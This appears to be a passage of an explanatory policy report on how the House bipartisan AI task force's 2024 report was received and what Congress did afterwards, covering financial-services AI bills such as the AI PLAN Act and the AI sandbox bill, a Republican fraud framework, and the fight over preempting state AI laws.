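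Bank scams are a demonstrable harm, so a law against them would be consistent with this advice. But the recommendations are about deepfakes in general, and the advice to examine existing laws leaves open whether a new one is needed. Pettersen's office overstated the report, as press releases often do, by presenting a broad recommendation as a specific one that matched her bill.

Appendix IV lists election integrity, Pettersen's other main concern in 2024, among the subjects that the task force had not fully explored. She had described AI as a threat to election integrity but did not claim that the report dealt with the subject, so her statements were accurate.

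## How was the report received, and what has Congress done since?

Business groups, civil rights organizations and at least one AI safety group welcomed the report, most of them within a day of its release. In May 2026 a House committee approved several bills that resemble the report's financial recommendations and sent them to the full House.

### Praise from business

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for American companies, said the report's findings and recommendations "closely align" with its call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach. Sector-specific regulation suits many of the Chamber's members because they would keep the regulators they already know. The Chamber also asked for a national privacy law that would override state ones. The task force had recommended privacy laws that apply generally and favor no technology. Congress could write such laws with or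 without overriding state ones.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) liked the incremental approach and warned against "a patchwork of 50 different AI regulations". Software companies sell nationwide, so different rules in each state would raise their costs. SIIA also praised the task force for recognizing the need for a "consolidated federal framework", although the task force's recommendation on state laws was for a study.

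The American Fintech Council (2024), a trade group for financial technology, said it "wholeheartedly agrees" with the recommendations and asked Congress to build on them. Its members stand to gain if banks and lenders adopt more AI.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, has less of a commercial interest but generally prefers light regulation. Its *House task force seeks regulations that protect AI innovation* contrasts the report with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which it considers heavy-handed, and argues that existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and safety can deal with discrimination and fraud by AI. That argument depends on agencies continuing to enforce those laws, and it has been harder to make since the CFPB retreated on lending in 2025.

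### Responses from civil rights, safety and research groups

Civil rights groups responded to the report, as well as industry. Iyer and Hendrix collected fifteen responses, including one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights. Maya Wiley, president of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said in its *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024) that faulty AI was rejecting mortgages for deserving families and "must be regulated", but she credited the task force with recognizing the need for guardrails. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, called the report an important step in recognizing the risk of bias, particularly in police use of facial recognition.

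The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, also praised Obernolte and Lieu, but said in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024) that "more work will be needed to develop appropriate laws".

These are mild statements from groups that wanted binding rules. One likely reason is that the report imposed no requirements, so each group could welcome the parts it agreed with. Another is that the Chamber, the Leadership Conference, the ACLU and the Center for AI Policy all responded to a 273-page report on the day it came out. Their statements are therefore better evidence of what they thought of its general approach than of its details.

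The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and research laboratories, had a more specific reservation. Its *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* points out that the task force supported federal funding for AI research but gave no amount. Seven months earlier, a bipartisan group of senators had recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research. CRA has an interest in the matter because many of its members depend on federal grants, but a recommendation without a figure does give Congress less to act on.

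The task force anticipated such complaints, writing that the report was "certainly not the final word on AI issues for Congress" and that lawmakers should use it as a tool for judging proposals. This is a fair reply to the Center for AI Policy, which was asking for the next step, but a weaker one to Wiley, because people denied mortgages because of a faulty model need a remedy now, and the incremental approach has no timetable. It also doesn't explain why the task force left out a research budget that senators had already agreed on.

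### Doubts about whether Congress would act

Reporters were skeptical from the first day. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* said quick action was unlikely, even though the task force had adopted its recommendations unanimously. It was unclear which recommendations, if any, would become law under Trump, and some conservative Republicans distrusted the agencies that work against misinformation. Obernolte accepted that the report would "only be effective if future Congresses implement some of the recommendations".

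In *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) also doubted that the report would shape legislation, mainly because the new administration insisted on light regulation. (Ghaffari-Tabrizi works on federal policy at Google.) This was a good reason to expect few new duties for AI companies, but it applies less to the chapter on financial services, which proposed no new duties for banks and aimed to help them adopt AI. In fact, the administration endorsed regulatory sandboxes in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

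### What replaced the task force

Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that the group should continue or perhaps become "a more formal select subcommittee", but House leaders let it lapse. Kudrin and colleagues wrote that delivering the report ended the task force's work, and Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025) called it "now-defunct" by May 2025.

The House's standing committees took over work on AI after the task force. The Financial Services Committee now has a Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican. In June 2026, the Science, Space, and Technology Committee approved ten AI bills, which it lists in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. They cover subjects such as AI education, federal data and the reporting of flaws in AI systems.

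Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, welcomed the ten bills, but her office complained that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities and kept others from being considered, including efforts on young people's exposure to AI and on data centers. Republicans could not have outvoted Democrats on the task force, which was evenly split. The commission that Jeffries set up in December 2025 isn't balanced either, because all its members are Democrats.

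Obernolte had favored small bills in 2024, but in June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its first part deals with frontier AI, the most capable models. Other parts cover education and help from the Department of Homeland Security against AI threats.

This time the groups disagreed openly, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, feared that audits would expose trade secrets. The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thought going without independent verification was riskier. Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the draft would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it. The contrast with December 2024 suggests that the report had pleased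 many groups partly because it required little of them.

### The AI PLAN Act

The Financial Services Committee approved its package of bills on AI and fraud on 13 May 2026. The AI PLAN Act, H.R. 2152, came from Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. The text they introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act* (2025), would require the departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce to report jointly to Congress within 180 days, and every year after that. Each report would contain:

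- the government's policies for defending markets, businesses and individuals against financial crime that uses AI
- a list of tools that agencies could use immediately
- a list of the further technology, staff and money they would need

The departments would have to consider risks including deepfakes, cloned voices, synthetic identities and false signals that disrupt markets. A synthetic identity is an invented person, often assembled from real and false details, whose name a criminal uses to open accounts. Within 90 days of each report, the departments would also recommend new laws and best practices.

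The Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Nunn Bills to Protect Retirees from Fraud, Combat AI Threats* (2026) describes the result as a "coordinated national strategy". The list of needs may be the most useful part, because it would include budget estimates that Congress could use to decide whether to fund them. Like Pettersen's bill, the Act would not itself stop a scam or compensate a victim.

The departments would have to consult six other officials, including the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Attorney General, whose department has no seat on Pettersen's proposed financial AI task force. The list omits the other federal bank regulators, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission. The committee later amended the bill, so the final version may differ on these points.

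The committee voted 52 to 0, so Pettersen either supported the bill or did not vote. The committee formally sent the amended version to the House on 24 June 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Practices, Logistics, Actions, and Necessities Act*, 2026). The bill then awaited a vote by the full House.

### A sandbox for firms instead of regulators

The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, H.R. 4801, was more controversial. It would require federal financial regulators to set up "AI Innovation Labs", where the companies they supervise could test AI with some rules relaxed.

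A company would first apply to run a test project. It would have to name the regulations or statutes it wanted the agency to waive or modify and propose another way to comply, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025). If the agency approved, the company could run the test on the agreed terms and would report its findings. The Senate version, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), describes this as experimenting "without expectation of enforcement actions".

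For example, a lender might want to try a complex model on applicants for small loans. It could ask for relief from a rule on how it explains refusals and offer to have staff review every refusal instead. If the review worked well, the regulator would have evidence for changing the rule, but if it failed, some applicants would have been refused loans without a proper explanation.

The task force's sandbox, by contrast, was for regulators' own experiments. The two ideas overlap a little, since regulators would learn something from companies' test reports. Ritchie Torres, the New York Democrat who sponsored the bill with French Hill, said it would give regulators a "safe and structured way" to engage with new technology. But companies would choose what to test, and they have more reason to propose products they want to sell than to look for the failures examiners most need to understand.

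ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, said in an article carried by Mass Insider that the bill was "rooted in" the recommendations of the task force and the Financial Services working group. The link to the task force is doubtful because Hill and Torres first introduced the bill on 5 August 2024, more than four months before the task force's report, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Chairman Hill Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Promote Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. A link to the working group is more plausible because its staff report came out eighteen days before the bill was introduced. Hill served on both bodies and could have carried ideas in either direction.

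Financial companies supported the bill. The American Fintech Council (2026) called it part of a "pragmatic roadmap". The trade association America's Credit Unions also backed it (*Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee*, 2026).

Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, strongly opposed the AI sandbox bill. In *AFR Statement on HFSC Passage of Disastrous AI Sandbox Legislation* (2026), Patrick Woodall called it a "giveaway to Big Tech and big banks" that would let firms experiment on people without obeying civil rights, consumer protection or bank stability laws. Woodall's phrase "free pass" overstates the case, because an agency would have to approve each test and could require other safeguards. The concern about civil rights is more serious, because a company could ask for relief from statutes as well as regulations,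 and customers' protection would depend on how strict the agency chose to be.

The committee approved the bill by 33 votes to 19. Neither Mass Insider nor America's Credit Unions lists the votes by name, so their accounts don't show how Pettersen voted. The record of the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026) shows that the committee amended this bill too and sent it to the House on the same day as the AI PLAN Act. Both bills were then waiting for a vote by the full House.

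### How the other measures compare with the recommendations

Two less prominent bills from the same meeting, both described in FindKnowDo's *HFS Advances Fraud-Prevention Legislation*, come closer to what the task force wanted. The FUTURES Act would require financial regulators to assess their own technology and identify gaps. The Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act would set up a voluntary pilot program to help small banks and credit unions get fraud-detection tools. This is more practical help than the task force's recommendation on small firms offered.

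Steil and Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, also proposed a resolution on AI in finance and housing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1007* (2026). It declares that regulators must enforce existing laws, including those against discrimination, and that AI rules should not burden smaller firms disproportionately. Much of it follows the six takeaways in the working group's staff report, so it is more likely based on that report than on the task force's. A resolution of this kind states the House's opinion and has no legal force.

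| Task force's recommendation | Closest later measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Help firms adopt AI responsibly | H.R. 4801, the sandbox bill | Approved in committee, 33 to 19 |
| Keep regulation from holding back small firms | One clause of H. Res. 1007 | Placed on the House calendar in March 2026 |
| Build up regulators' expertise | FUTURES Act | Approved in committee, May 2026 |
| Support principles-based regulation | None of these measures | |
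| Consider sandboxes for regulators | H.R. 4801, but only in part | Approved in committee, 33 to 19 |
| Maintain protections for consumers and investors | One clause of H. Res. 1007 | Placed on the House calendar in March 2026 |

Congress's follow-up has been weakest on consumer protection. The sandbox bill would allow exceptions to existing rules, and the resolution that supports enforcing those rules would not bind any agency.

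On 15 September 2026 the House passed a bill to give state and local police more resources for investigating financial scams against older people, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bill to Give Local Police More Tools* (2026). The description matches the GUARD Act, another of Nunn's bills, which the committee approved in May by 52 to 0. The GUARD Act would let police spend existing federal grants on such cases and get federal help tracing stolen cryptocurrency.

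### The Republicans' fraud plan

The committee's Republican staff published their framework on fraud, *Fighting Back*, on 22 July 2026. They found that no federal body was responsible for coordinating fraud prevention. Victims also faced more than a dozen complaint portals, which the staff thought was one reason so few reported their losses.

Orrick reports that, besides the interagency task forces, the staff recommended a single system for fraud data, sanctions on scam operators and a national awareness campaign. They also wanted to remove barriers that stop banks from sharing information with each other and with other industries. This would ease small banks' shortage of fraud data, on which the House task force had made no recommendation, and could help with scams that start on a phone network or social media site.

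The staff endorsed the STOP Payments Fraud Act, which would give banks more freedom to hold money when they suspect fraud. A delay gives the real customer, or a relative who suspects something is wrong, time to intervene, but it would also hold up some legitimate payments.

According to Pape (2026), in *GOP fraud plan* for American Banker, they did not recommend that banks repay customers who are tricked into sending money. Britain, by contrast, has required payment firms to reimburse most victims of such scams since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. Having to repay customers gives banks more reason to stop these payments. The usual objection is that it also makes banks pay for crimes that begin elsewhere and may make customers less careful.

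### The dispute over state laws

According to Kudrin and colleagues' summary of the report's chapter on federal preemption, the task force described several ways for Congress to override state AI laws. Congress could apply uniform rules nationwide, ban state action for a time, or set either a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. The task force acknowledged that states can experiment and fit laws to local needs. The chapter recommended only that Congress commission a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI in different sectors.

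In May 2025, within five months of the report's release, Republicans on a House committee advanced a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The vote was 30 to 24 along party lines, LAist reported. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America said the moratorium could stop California from regulating automated decisions and from enforcing laws that protect voters from deepfakes. Obernolte told Privacy Daily that states could still enforce their ordinary consumer protection laws.

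Both may have been right. A state could have sued a company for deceiving customers with AI under its general law against deception, but would have had trouble enforcing a law written specifically for AI. A ten-year ban passed before any study was very different from the incremental approach that Obernolte's task force had recommended.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn, and a letter released by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, urged congressional leaders to keep it out of the annual defense bill. The letter also opposed a planned executive order that would threaten states with losing federal funding. Congress left the moratorium out of the defense bill, but President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and presidential advisers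 to draft a federal law that would override them.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state laws remained in force unless a court blocked them or Congress overrode them. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination as an example of flawed state regulation. The state's legislature had by then postponed the act to June 2026.
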